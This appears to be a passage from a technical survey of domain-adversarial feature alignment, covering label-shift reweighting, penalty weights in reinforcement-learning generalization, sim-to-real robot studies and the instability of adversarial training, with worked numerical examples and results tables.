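The weights depend on how common each label is in the target, where no labels are available. If generalized label shift holds, the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes in both domains, and its source mistakes are enough to correct its target predictions:

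w = C⁻¹ μ

Each entry of the matrix C is the share of source examples with a given pair of predicted and true labels, and μ lists how often the classifier predicts each label in the target. Suppose it is wrong 10% of the time for either label. In level B it predicts "left" for 26% of states, and the two equations are

0.72 · w_left + 0.02 · w_right = 0.26

0.08 · w_left + 0.18 · w_right = 0.74

The solution gives the correct weights, 0.25 and 4. Inverting C can be numerically unstable when data is limited, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues look for the non-negative weights that fit best. Their reweighted versions of three adaptation methods beat the originals on image classification, especially when the label frequencies differed a lot.

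The formula is somewhat circular because it needs features that already satisfy the condition the weights are meant to bring about. It also cannot detect wrong matches. In the example of reversed labels, each label is equally common in both domains, so the weights are 1 and have no effect.

In *Robust Domain Adaptation*, Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020) let the weights depend on the features instead of the labels. They split the remaining risk of failure into two errors. The invariance error measures how much the feature distributions still differ after weighting, and the transferability error measures how much the labels of matching features differ. Without weights, both errors can be zero only if each label is equally common in the two domains, and weighting removes this restriction. Their method uses predicted labels in place of the missing target labels. It remained robust when they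 strongly altered the label frequencies in the source domain, whereas methods based on invariant features got considerably worse.

Such flexible weights can undermine the penalty. Suppose red walls appear in 80% of frames in one level and 20% in another. Weighting the first level's red frames by 0.25 and its other frames by 4 would make the colour proportions match, so the penalty would no longer push the encoder to hide wall colour. The weights should depend on the best action and as little else as possible.

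### The best action is unknown during training

An image classifier has correct labels in its source domain. A reinforcement learning agent gets rewards but has no list of the best actions in any level, so it would have to use the actions its current policy chooses instead. It can count these actions on the training levels without inverting a matrix.

Early in training, the policy is nearly random, so its actions depend little on the state. The features for each chosen action then have almost the same distribution as the features overall, and conditional alignment does almost the same thing as the ordinary penalty. Later, the policy's systematic mistakes put states in the wrong categories. If the agent wrongly goes left at some junctions, the penalty pushes their features towards those of junctions where left is correct, which could make the mistake harder to unlearn. Expert demonstrations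 would provide better categories. The designer could also use only states where the chosen action had a clearly positive estimated advantage, but the critic that produces these estimates is still learning too.

A typical batch is also too small to cover every combination of level and action. Procgen has 15 actions, so 200 levels give 3,000 combinations, but a typical batch has only 2,048 frames. The designer would also have to group Procgen's interchangeable actions so that equivalent situations aren't treated as different.

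### A small penalty weight

The simplest remedy is to keep λ small, which requires no knowledge of the best actions. In the left-right example, suppose each mistake costs c and the encoder may cause mistakes in a share e of states in both levels. The agent then goes left in a share 0.8 − e of states in level A and 0.2 + e in level B. With an ideal discriminator, the encoder minimizes

c · e + λ · I(e), where I(e) = ln 2 − H(0.8 − e)

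Here H(p) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p. At e = 0, each additional mistake removes ln 4 = 1.386 nats of level information, and this rate falls as e grows. If λ is below c/1.386, or about 0.72c, even the first mistake hurts the encoder's objective more than the smaller penalty helps it, so the encoder keeps all the information it needs. At λ = 2c, the encoder causes mistakes in 18% of states.

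The same λ could still discourage memorization. Suppose there are 200 levels, half like A and half like B. Features that identify each level carry 5.30 nats, about 5.1 more than the best action requires. Recognizing the level can prevent at most one mistake per step, worth c, so identifying every level isn't worth the penalty once λ exceeds about 0.2c. If λ is between 0.2c and 0.72c, the penalty would keep the features from fully identifying each level and wouldn't cause any mistakes.

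A real game may have no such range. Some mistakes lower the return more than others, and the encoder first drops the distinctions that least affect the training return, including some that matter in a new level. A weak discriminator also lets the encoder keep level information with little penalty. Partly identifying the level takes fewer than 5.3 nats and may still be enough to replay some routes. Since those routes raise the training return, training on reward preserves the level information behind them along with the information the agent needs.

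## Hiding from a robot policy whether an image is simulated or real

When a robot learns partly in simulation, the simulator can easily produce thousands of labelled images or successful trajectories, while each real demonstration takes up a robot and a person's time. The simulator is therefore the source domain, the real world is the target domain, and the discriminator is trained to tell their features apart.

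Most of these robot policies learn by imitation instead of from rewards. The policy learns to reproduce a demonstrator's action for each observation, and its error in predicting that action replaces the PPO loss in the penalized objective. The demonstrations are fixed, so the data do not shift as the policy changes, but simulated and real demonstrations can still cover different situations.

Feature-level confusion is one of three common ways to deal with the difference in appearance between simulated and real images. Another is image translation, which VR-Goggles uses and which changes the pixels before they reach the encoder. The third, domain randomization, varies the simulator's colours, textures and lighting so widely that a real image looks like one more variation.

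### Weakly paired images of a hook

In an early study, Tzeng, Devin and colleagues (2015), in *Adapting Deep Visuomotor Representations with Weak Pairwise Constraints*, taught a PR2 robot to put a loop of rope on the hook of a supermarket scale. They had 4,000 crude simulated images with known hook positions and 100 real images without labels. Training went as follows:

1. A network learned to predict the hook's position from the simulated images.
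2. For each real image, the program found the simulated image with the most similar early-layer features, and copied its hook position as a label.
3. The network trained again on all the images. The loss combined the position error, the uniform-label confusion loss, and the squared distance between the features of each matched pair.
4. With the encoder frozen, a controller learned the task on the real robot.

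The last step used guided policy search, a reinforcement learning method in which a neural network learns to copy examples from simple controllers that know the hook's position. The simulator's physics therefore never had to match the real world's, and Tzeng and colleagues left that problem to future work.

The matching in step 2 was fairly accurate. With a fixed camera, the hook positions in a pair differed by 5.9 cm on average, compared with 22.7 cm for random pairs and 4.1 cm for the best possible pairs. Adding the confusion loss to step 1 made no clear difference, with an average of 6.1 cm.

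The table shows how often the robot got the loop onto the hook. Each figure covers three training runs with 14 attempts each.

| Training of the encoder | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Simulated images only | 38.1 ± 8 |
| Both alignment losses, random pairs | 33.3 ± 16 |
| Both alignment losses, matched pairs | 76.2 ± 16 |
| 500 labelled real images | 71.4 ± 14 |

Good pairs were essential, partly because random pairs also give the real images wrong labels. The robot experiment does not isolate the effect of the confusion loss, because every version with matched pairs also used it.

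A simpler test, in which the network located the robot's own gripper, did show differences between the losses. Training on simulated images alone gave an average error of 25.4 cm. Adding the confusion loss reduced this to 6.7 cm, but five labelled real images on their own gave 4.4 cm. Combining the confusion loss with five exact pairs gave 4.0 cm. According to Tzeng and colleagues, confusion alone gives the network no way to learn how the camera angle differs between the domains, which is a familiar weakness of marginal alignment.

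### Three methods compared on 612 grasps each

*Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping* (Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues, 2017) compared feature confusion, image translation and randomization on the same task. A network predicted whether a motor command would lead to a successful grasp, and a hand-written routine used these predictions to steer the arm. The network learned from recorded grasp outcomes, so this was supervised prediction, not reinforcement learning or imitation.

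The GraspGAN experiments used up to 9.4 million real images from six robot arms and about 8 million simulated samples of random shapes built from blocks. For feature confusion, a gradient reversal layer followed the last convolutional layer. For image translation, GraspGAN made simulated images look real, whereas VR-Goggles makes real images look simulated. Translating the simulated images adds no computation when the robot runs. Extra losses keep the arm and the objects in the same place, since a translated image with a moved object would no longer match its label.

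The table gives the percentage of successful grasps on 36 objects not in the training data. Each score comes from 612 grasps, so its standard error is about two percentage points.

| Labelled real images | Real only | Simple mixing | Randomized | Reversed gradient | Randomized, reversed gradient | Translated, reversed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,402,875 | 67.7 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 72.6 | 76.7 |
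| 1,880,363 | 64.9 | 69.6 | 70.2 | 68.1 | 66.5 | 74.1 |
| 939,777 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| 188,094 | 35.5 | 58.4 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 68.5 |
| 93,841 | 31.1 | 39.9 | 51.0 | 59.3 | 43.8 | 60.0 |

The reversed gradient beat simple mixing in four of the five rows, but it was also combined with separate normalization of simulated and real features, as were all the other versions except simple mixing and the one without simulated data. This normalization removes differences in the average and spread of each feature map without needing a discriminator. The two randomized versions give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the penalty. Between those two, the penalty lowered the success rate in three rows and raised it in two. The only difference much larger than its standard error is a seven-point loss in the row with the least real data.

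Image translation has stronger support. Without any labelled real images, the grasping success rate was 23.5% after training on plain simulated images, 36.0% on randomized ones and 63.4% on ones translated by GraspGAN. Training on 939,777 labelled real images gave about the same success rate as the translated images. GraspGAN needed all the real images, but not their labels. The grasping network in this test trained only on translated images, so feature confusion cannot explain the gain.

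### A reaching policy with a locked source encoder

Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies*, trained a Baxter robot to reach for a blue block on a cluttered table. Their policy consists of a perception network, which reduces the camera image to three numbers giving the block's position, and a control network, which turns this position and the joint angles into joint velocities. The control network learned by imitation, reproducing the velocities recorded in 333 simulated trajectories.

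Only the perception network had to adapt to real images. Zhang and colleagues trained a source encoder on simulated images, froze it, and started a second encoder from the same weights. They then trained the second encoder with the flipped-label loss to make its features for real images resemble the source encoder's features for simulated ones. They also trained it on a small number of real images with known block positions, because the adversarial loss alone was not enough.

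Ordinary fine-tuning gave an average error of 2.8 cm. Training with the adversarial loss gave 2.7 cm with half as many labelled images and 3.0 cm with a quarter as many. The final policy needed 93 labelled and 186 unlabelled real images, and reached the block in 97.8% of attempts. That success rate also reflects a last stage in which both networks trained together, so the label savings are more attributable to the adversarial loss than the success rate is.

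Zhang and colleagues also found that transfer improved when they continually adjusted the penalty weight to keep the discriminator's average loss between 0.26 and 0.30. Random guessing would give a loss of 0.693, whereas a loss of 0.28 corresponds to giving the correct domain a probability of about 76%. The features that transferred well therefore still contained a good deal of information about the domain.

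### Policies that keep track of the domain

Later work often skips adaptation and trains one policy on both simulated and real demonstrations, which is called co-training. The mixing ratio w is the share of training examples that come from the target domain. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied co-training in detail on one task, where a robot pushes a T-shaped object across a table to a target position.

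The robot policies were diffusion policies, which start with random noise in place of the next few actions and remove it in small steps, guided by the recent observations. If the demonstrations contain two different good actions, a diffusion policy can produce either one instead of their average.

Co-training helped a lot when real data were scarce. With 10 real demonstrations, a policy trained on them alone succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, and the best co-trained policy in 14. With 50 demonstrations, the numbers were 10 and 19.

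None of these policies had a domain-confusion penalty, so Wei and colleagues could check whether ordinary training would hide the domain by itself. They trained probes to identify the domain from the features of four of the policies that ran on the real robot. Probes on the observation features were always right, and probes on the last layer before the action were right in 74%, 84%, 89% and 93% of cases. If the two domains were equally common in the test, a probe accuracy of 74% means the last layer kept at least 0.12 nats of information about the domain, and 93% means it kept at least 0.44, out of a possible 0.69.

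Wei and colleagues conclude that high-performing policies learn to tell the domains apart, but their probes are too limited to show that a policy which separates the domains better also pushes better. There were only four probes, and the results come without success rates for the same policies.

A second set of experiments gives stronger evidence because Wei and colleagues replaced the real world with a second simulator, which let them control each difference between the domains and test every policy 200 times. Making the two domains look identical raised the success rate when the physics matched but lowered it slightly when the physics differed. Adding a domain label as an input reversed that drop. Matching the physics on its own raised the success rate by 15.5%.

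The demonstrations also differed in style, because a near-optimal planner produced the simulated ones and a person steered the robot in the real ones. The policy can therefore use the domain to predict whose behaviour to copy. But hiding the domain helped once the physics matched, which suggests that the difference in physics is the main reason to keep domain information in the features.

A policy that separates the domains can still learn from both. In the target simulator, the error on unseen demonstrations fell in proportion to

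(simulated demonstrations)^−0.332 · (target demonstrations)^−0.397

so doubling the simulated data cut the error by about 21% and doubling the target data cut it by about 24%. When Wei and colleagues traced a real run back to the most similar training examples, most were real, even though there were ten times as many simulated demonstrations. They suggest that the simulated ones fill in situations that the real ones missed.

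### Aligning features and robot positions together

In *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) add an alignment loss to co-training. The loss uses optimal transport, the same idea as the Wasserstein distance. They compute the transport plan directly on small batches, so they don't train a discriminator or critic. The policy learns by imitation from 10 to 25 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task.

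The method's main departure from WAPPO is in what it transports. Moving features alone gives marginal alignment, so Cheng and colleagues want to match features and actions jointly. Because simulated and real controllers may represent the same movement differently, they use the robot's own pose x in place of the action. The cost of matching simulated frame i with real frame j is

C_ij = α₁ · d(z_i, z_j) + α₂ · d(x_i, x_j)

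where d is a distance and α₁ and α₂ set the importance of each part.

Suppose the gripper is at the left (x = 0) and at the right (x = 1) equally often in both domains. The encoder gives simulated frames the feature z = x and real frames the mirrored feature z = 1 − x. The two feature distributions match perfectly, as in the earlier example of reversed labels, so a domain-confusion penalty would not correct the mirroring. Let α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 2. Pairing frames with equal features gives a loss of 2 per pair, because their poses differ, while pairing frames with equal poses gives a loss of 1. The plan with the lowest loss therefore pairs frames by pose, and the encoder can remove the remaining loss only by giving paired frames the same feature.

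The pose only partly indicates the right action. At the start of an episode, the gripper may be in the same place whether the object is to its left or its right, in which case only the features can determine the match.

The real demonstrations also cover only part of the table. Ordinary transport has to move all the mass, so it would match simulated frames from the uncovered part with real frames that show something else. Cheng and colleagues use unbalanced transport, which allows the plan to leave some frames out at a price:

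min over Π of Σ Π_ij C_ij + τ · KL(Π1‖p) + τ · KL(Πᵀ1‖q) + ε · Σ Π_ij ln Π_ij

Here Π_ij is the mass that moves from frame i to frame j, Π1 and Πᵀ1 are the total masses the plan uses from each frame, and p and q are the masses available. A small τ reduces the penalty for leaving frames out. The last term, with weight ε, spreads the plan out so that a fast algorithm can find it.

A random batch might still pair the start of one task with the end of another. The program therefore picks pairs of trajectories with similar poses, allowing for differences in speed. A pair of identical trajectories gets a sampling weight of 0.52, while a pair at a normalized distance of 0.5 gets 0.007.

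The table shows success rates on the real robot, averaged over tasks. The new conditions were object positions, shapes or textures that the real demonstrations did not include.

| Input and test | Real data only | Co-training | With optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, familiar conditions | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Images, new conditions | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3D points, familiar conditions | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
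| 3D points, new conditions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The image results cover three tasks, and the scores are consistent with ten attempts at each. If so, a gain from 0.53 to 0.73 is six extra successes in 30 attempts, which is encouraging but not conclusive. All four rows show a gain.

Cheng and colleagues did not test an adversarial penalty, but in simulation they tested another form of marginal alignment, maximum mean discrepancy, which matches average features without regard to the robot's pose. For image policies in familiar conditions, it scored 0.50, compared with 0.71 for plain co-training, which has no explicit alignment, and 0.78 for optimal transport.

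These tasks suit alignment well. The robot grasps objects and moves them slowly, and Cheng and colleagues assume that the right action for a given state is nearly the same in both domains. They acknowledge that their method does not address differences in physics.

### Disjoint, structured and overlapping features

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, ask how much alignment a co-trained policy needs. They start with the diffusion policy that would fit the training data perfectly. At each step, it combines the direction suggested by the real demonstrations with the direction suggested by the simulated ones. The weight on the real direction is

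w · p_real / ( w · p_real + (1 − w) · p_sim )

Here p_real measures how strongly the real demonstrations support the current action, and p_sim measures the same for the simulated ones. Demonstrations with similar features count most in both. The encoder affects this weight because it determines which demonstrations those are.

For a real image and a mixing ratio of w = 0.1, there are three cases:

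- When the features are disjoint, simulated and real images lie far apart. Then p_sim is almost zero, the weight on real data is almost 1, and the policy learns nothing from simulation.
- When the features overlap completely, p_sim can equal p_real. The weight on real data is then 0.1, and the policy mostly follows simulated actions even where they are wrong for the real robot.
- When the alignment is structured, matching situations are close but still distinguishable. If p_sim is a twentieth of p_real, the weight on real data is 0.69.

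Structured features also let simulation fill gaps in the real data. If no real demonstration resembles the current situation, p_real might fall to a fiftieth of p_sim. The weight on real data then drops to 0.002, so the policy follows the simulated demonstrations.

Lei and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with three inputs and two outputs, using about 30 target samples and 3,000 source samples. They set the distance between the domains by hand along one input. The model memorized the target samples when the inputs were disjoint, and its outputs scattered between the source and target answers when the inputs overlapped. At a moderate distance, it reproduced the target pattern well, including parts the target samples did not cover.

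The degree of alignment explained about 50% of the variation in the toy model's error, and the mixing ratio about 20%. These shares depend on which distances and ratios the experiment included, but they still support the claim that a better ratio cannot make up for badly placed features. When the inputs were disjoint or overlapping, changing the ratio had almost no effect.

### Overlapping plots and perfect probes

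Lei and colleagues used three tasks in their robot experiments: assembling a nut, putting away a mug and hanging up a mug. Each had 50 human demonstrations in the target domain and about 3,000 simulated trajectories. The target was sometimes the real world and sometimes a second simulator, as in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. Simply pooling the two sets of data gives a mixing ratio of 0.016. All the policies learned by imitation.

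Without any alignment loss, the features from the two domains moved closer together at moderate mixing ratios. Policies with closer features, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, generally succeeded more often, with correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. The exception was when the two simulators looked similar but differed in the mass, friction and size of objects. In that setting, closer features could go with lower success.

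A small network trained on the features identified the domain almost 100% of the time in every setting, even at suitable ratios, where plots of the features misleadingly showed the two domains overlapping.

Lei and colleagues then removed the gradient reversal layer but kept the domain classifier, so training pushed the encoder to make the domains easier to separate. The average success rate fell from 0.52 to 0.47, with drops on all three tasks. Since the features already revealed the domain before this change, the drop probably came from moving the features of matching situations in different domains apart.

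They also varied the weight of the adversarial penalty. With no penalty, the features of simulated and real images stayed fairly far apart. A weight of 0.05 brought them closer while preserving differences between the domains. A weight of 0.5 suppressed those differences too, and closer features again coincided with lower success.

### Adversarial alignment with a domain label

Lei and colleagues compared four additions to co-training. One was a simplified version of Cheng and colleagues' optimal transport loss, without the sampling of similar trajectories. Another was an adversarial discriminator with a penalty weight of 0.1, which began training after 5,000 steps.

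Lei and colleagues call their adversarial version ADDA, after the 2017 method with separate source and target encoders. But their training procedure uses one shared encoder and mentions reversed gradients, so it is closer to the domain-adversarial network of Ganin and colleagues. As printed, the objective omits the sign change, so the encoder would minimize the discriminator's loss and make the domains easier to tell apart. Lei and colleagues also cite *In-N-On* (2025), which learns from first-person video of people, as a recent example of adversarial alignment.

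The third addition was classifier-free guidance, which gives the policy a domain label. During training, the program removes the label from 20% of examples, so the policy learns to act with and without it. When the robot runs, it combines the two outputs:

(1 + g) · output with label − g · output without label

If the output with the label "real" is 10 and the output without it is 6, then g = 1 gives 14, g = 0 gives 10 and g = −0.5 gives 8. A positive g exaggerates the difference between the domains, and a negative g moves the policy toward what they have in common. Wei and colleagues had found that the label helped at g = 0 but that positive values did not improve on plain co-training.

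The fourth addition combines the label with the discriminator. The policy receives the features and the label side by side, but the discriminator receives only the features. The encoder can then remove domain information from the features in response to the penalty, because the policy still gets that information from the label.

Lei and colleagues tested every method on the real robot at three mixing ratios, with 30 attempts for each task and ratio. They report results at each task's best ratio, which gives 90 attempts per method. The last column pools all 270 attempts per method.

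| Method | Best ratio for each task (%) | All three ratios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 28 | – |
| Co-training | 51 | 39 |
| Optimal transport | 48 | 39 |
| Adversarial penalty | 48 | 38 |
| Domain label, g = 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Penalty and label, g = 0 | 62 | 52 |
| Penalty and label, g = −0.5 | 70 | 54 |

The combined method's best result is 19 points above co-training, which Lei and colleagues round to a gain of about 20%. Their text also gives a success rate of about 74%, but their table shows 21 out of 30, or 70%.

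Choosing the best ratio after seeing the test results inflates every method's score, so the pooled figures are a fairer guide. They still show a gain of 16 points, nearly four times its standard error if we count only random variation between individual attempts. Differences between training runs could add to this uncertainty. The negative g seems to contribute little, since the same combination had a pooled score of 52% without it.

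Neither the penalty nor the label made a clear difference on the real robot when used alone. In simulation, the penalty and optimal transport had helped at moderate mixing ratios and hurt at extreme ones. On the real robot, the penalty alone also did poorly at the lowest ratio, 0.016, succeeding in 29 of 90 attempts, compared with 41 for co-training. At that ratio, a batch of 256 contains only about four real images, which gives the discriminator little to learn from. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the label alone, which uses no discriminator, also succeeded in 29 attempts, and the penalty and label together succeeded in 50.

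### Why physics is harder to hide than appearance

Suppose a robot has to slide a block 2 cm. In the simulator, it must move its arm 2 cm, but in the real world the block slips and the arm must move 3 cm. If the features hide the domain, the policy receives the same input in both cases. With equal amounts of data from each domain, a policy trained to minimize squared error would move the arm 2.5 cm, which is wrong in both. A diffusion policy would move it 2 cm half the time and 3 cm the other half. If the physics matched, the correct movement would be 2 cm in both domains, so hiding the domain would not cause an error.

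Once the policy knows the state, a difference in lighting gives no further information about the best action, but in the sliding example the best action depends entirely on the domain.

How much it hurts a policy to hide whether an image is simulated or real depends on the task. A gripper that holds an object firmly moves it by the same amount whatever the friction, which helps explain why alignment worked for Cheng and colleagues. Pushing depends on friction throughout, but the policy can see that the block has stopped short and push again, and its recent observations may reveal how the block responds. This may be why the perfectly rendered simulator in the study by Wei and colleagues lowered success only slightly.

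As with WAPPO's target buffer, hiding whether an image is simulated or real is safe only if the two datasets show similar situations. If the object is always on the left in the real demonstrations but appears everywhere in the simulated ones, a discriminator would push the encoder to obscure the object's position. Unbalanced transport reduces this problem by leaving out unmatched frames.

Giving the policy a domain label can resolve the conflict over physics, but only if the policy has real actions to learn from. WAPPO receives target images without rewards, so its policy could never learn what to do differently when the label is "real". The same would be true of a robot policy trained with rewards in simulation and adapted with unlabelled real images. None of these robot studies tested an adversarial penalty in that setting, so their results provide little evidence about agents that learn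 entirely from simulated rewards.

Without real actions, a designer can vary the simulator's physics and hope that the policy handles the real world as one more variation. Bousmalis and colleagues tried this by varying the mass and friction of simulated objects, while also using the reversed gradient and 10% of the real data. The success rate rose from 71.9% to 74.0% with the block shapes and fell from 69.6% to 68.6% with realistic models of household objects. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

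## Why adversarial training becomes unstable as the policy changes

An on-policy agent's discriminator trains on different images after every policy update, unlike the discriminators for the robot policies that imitate fixed demonstrations. But adversarial training can fail to converge even on fixed data, and a game with only two numbers can show why.

### A game that never settles

One player chooses a number x, the other chooses y, and the outcome is

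f(x, y) = x · y

The first player tries to make f small and the second tries to make it large. At x = y = 0, neither player can gain by changing only their own number, which makes this point a Nash equilibrium. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, the updates are

x ← x − η · y

y ← y + η · x

From the point (1, 0), a step of 0.1 leads to (1, 0.1), which is slightly further from the equilibrium. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that every such step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, the players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps while spiralling outwards, and after 100 steps the distance is 1.64 times as large. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. After 200 steps of 0.05, the distance has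 still grown to 1.28 times its original size.

The order of the updates matters. If the second player uses the new value of x in its update, the distance stays within about 5% of its starting value, and the players circle without spiralling out. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that in larger games of this type, simultaneous updates diverge at any step size, while alternating updates stay bounded if the steps are small enough. With a gradient reversal layer, as in DARL, the encoder and discriminator normally update simultaneously. Raileanu and Fergus hold one network fixed while they update the other, and WAPPO also alternates.

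Let x be the gap between the encoder's average features for two domains, and let y be the slope of a linear Wasserstein critic. The critic's estimate of the distance is x · y, which the encoder lowers and the critic raises. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) uses a nearly identical example to explain why GANs oscillate. While the gap is positive, the critic's slope keeps rising and the encoder closes the gap. When the gap reaches zero, the slope is at its steepest, so the next update pushes the two averages past each other. The gap is now negative, so the critic's slope falls until it changes sign, and the cycle repeats in the opposite direction.

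Roy and Konidaris note that WAPPO's encoder moves both distributions, whereas a GAN's generator moves only one. If each domain's features move freely, the gap between them changes twice as fast at the same learning rate, and 100 simultaneous steps of 0.1 enlarge the cycle by a factor of about 2.7 instead of 1.64.

Real networks do not always behave like this. According to Mescheder and colleagues, ordinary GAN training can converge near an equilibrium if both distributions spread smoothly through the whole space. Their counterexample applies when the data lie on thin surfaces, which is also when a domain classifier's gradient vanishes.

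### The learning rate in domain-adversarial training

The task loss can stabilize the game because it pulls the encoder towards features useful for the task. *Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) analyses the training as a game between three players: the encoder, the label predictor and the discriminator. The encoder and label predictor both gain from a lower task loss, while the encoder and discriminator compete over the domain loss.

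Near an equilibrium, the players' motion can combine a pull of strength p towards the equilibrium with a rotation of speed b around it. If the rotation is faster than the pull, ordinary gradient descent settles only if the learning rate satisfies

η < 2p / (b² − p²)

In the xy game there is no pull, so p = 0 and no learning rate works. Acuna and colleagues give a three-player example with p = 3 and b ≈ 99. They state an upper limit of 0.0062 on the learning rate, but their formula gives 0.0006. At 0.0062, the distance from the equilibrium in the rotating direction would grow by 16% per step.

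The instability in this example comes from the finite step size, since the same game would settle if the players moved continuously. Acuna and colleagues therefore use Runge-Kutta methods, which follow the continuous path more closely. The simplest one makes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and then updates the weights with the average of the old and new gradients:

w ← w − (η/2) · [ v(w) + v(w − η · v(w)) ]

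Here w contains the weights of all three networks, and v(w) contains the gradient of each network's own loss. In the three-player example, this raises the largest stable learning rate from about 0.0006 to about 0.0067. Each update needs two gradient computations, but training took less than twice as long.

On a task that transfers a classifier from rendered objects to real images, the Runge-Kutta method raised target accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%. Combined with a stronger adaptation method, it reached 76.4% after 10,500 updates, compared with 72.9% after 29,500 for gradient descent with momentum. The first comparison also involved a larger learning rate and a batch size of 128, so the gain may not come entirely from the optimizer.

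Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, improved stability by training the network to keep its task loss low even after a small worst-case change to the weights. This leads to a flat region of the task loss, where the gradient changes slowly between updates. In their experiments, training became unstable and accuracy fell when the task loss became more sharply curved. Smoothing the task loss raised the target accuracy of an ordinary reversed-gradient network by 0.8 to 1.5 points on four image transfers, and by 0.6 to 5.3 points when the encoder was a vision transformer.

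Adam, the usual optimizer in deep reinforcement learning, did poorly in two studies of adversarial training. Rangwani and colleagues found that it reached more sharply curved regions of the loss than plain gradient descent and gave a higher target error. In a digit-recognition test by Acuna and colleagues, Adam diverged at learning rates above 0.001 and was the least stable of the standard optimizers. In applied work, *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment* (2026) still warns that adversarial training may not reach a Nash equilibrium. All of this evidence comes from supervised learning on fixed datasets, so it is an inference that the same learning-rate limits apply to PPO agents.

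### A better policy changes the discriminator's task

In on-policy training, the optimal discriminator can change even if the encoder does not. Suppose two levels each take the agent 50 steps to finish, and it then learns to finish level A in 24. If it plays both levels equally often, A's share of the frames falls from 50% to 32%. A discriminator trained on the even split will now overestimate the probability of A until it has adjusted.

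PPO's limit on policy updates offers only partial protection, because small changes add up over an episode. Suppose an agent needs 24 correct moves to reach a new part of a level and makes each with probability 0.83. It gets through without a mistake in 1% of episodes. Now suppose an update makes every correct move 1.2 times as likely, the point at which PPO's clipping removes the incentive for further increases. Each probability rises to 0.996, and the agent gets through in 91% of episodes. Real updates rarely improve every move at once, but the example shows how a new area can suddenly fill the next batch.

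This can start a feedback loop between the policy, the discriminator and the encoder. Suppose levels A and B contain the same two rooms in the same visual style, and the agent has so far stayed in the first room of both.

1. The policy improves on level A, and the agent now spends half of its time there in the second room. In level B it still never leaves the first.
2. The discriminator has no experience of the second room, so its output there is arbitrary and the encoder's penalty gradient is mostly noise.
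3. After more training, the discriminator learns that the second room always means level A. With equal numbers of frames from each level, its accuracy can rise from 50% to 75%, and the features now carry 0.22 nats of level information.
4. The reversed gradient pushes the features of the two rooms together, just when the actor needs to tell them apart.
5. If the actor loses track of which room it is in, its return on level A falls and it may stop reaching the second room. The discriminator then has less to detect, the penalty weakens, and the encoder can learn to separate the rooms again.

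The conflict disappears if the agent also learns to reach the second room in level B and spends as much time there. If level B is permanently harder, the pressure to hide the second room remains. The reward objective may also be strong enough to preserve the distinction between the rooms, which stops the loop at step 4.

This loop is an inference from how the losses work. The main published results for DARL, WAPPO and IDAAC are returns and measurements of trained features, which cannot show whether the loop occurred during training. The loop should be weaker in DARL, because it trains on a replay buffer that mixes new rooms with older experience.

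### Lasting damage from early data

A lagging discriminator can catch up if the policy stops changing. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, in which early data harm generalization long after the data distribution has stopped changing.

They first tested this with image classification, where they could control the data. They trained a network for 2,500 passes over CIFAR-10, with incomplete or mislabelled data for the first 1,000. In one version, the network started with a small part of the dataset and received more images after each pass, much as an agent gradually discovers new states. The final 1,500 passes used the full, correctly labelled dataset. Training accuracy recovered almost completely, but test accuracy stayed lower than it would have been with good data throughout.

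Igl and colleagues explain this with "legacy features", which a network learns early and keeps because they still work reasonably well. A further experiment supports this explanation, because the network eventually generalized well when its early features were almost useless for the final task, probably because it had to replace them. The lasting harm was greatest when the early features were useful but not ideal.

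Their remedy is to train a new network from random weights to copy the current agent's actions and values, then replace the old network with it. The new network learns from a policy that is already fairly good, so its data change less. On six Procgen games with 500 training levels, this improved PPO's average return on unseen levels. In Climber, the return improved on unseen levels but not on training levels, as we would expect if the new network had learned better features for the same behaviour.

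Loss of plasticity is a separate problem, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn. One possible cause is dead neurons, which no longer respond to any input. Dead neurons are unlikely to be the main cause of poor generalization in the image experiments by Igl and colleagues, because networks with nearly useless early features recovered well. An agent that trains for much longer could still lose plasticity.

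A domain-confusion penalty could interact with both problems. A gradual increase in λ protects the encoder from an untrained discriminator, but it lets the encoder learn level-specific features early in training, and some of these may persist as legacy features. Replacing the encoder with a new network could remove them, but the discriminator would then need retraining on the new features. Igl and colleagues did not use such a penalty, so neither effect has direct experimental support.

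### Telling successful confusion from a failed discriminator

A fall in the discriminator's accuracy can be misleading. When Rangwani and colleagues smoothed the discriminator's loss instead of the task loss, the discriminator became less accurate at identifying the domain, which could look as if the features were hiding it better. But the model's accuracy on the target domain fell from 54.3% to 51.0%, whereas smoothing only the task loss raised it to 55.7%.

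The table lists tests that can separate the likely causes of common symptoms.

| Symptom | Possible causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator at chance | Level information is gone, or the discriminator is too weak or no longer learning | Train new probes of several sizes on frozen features, and check that the same discriminator can identify levels from an agent trained with λ = 0 |
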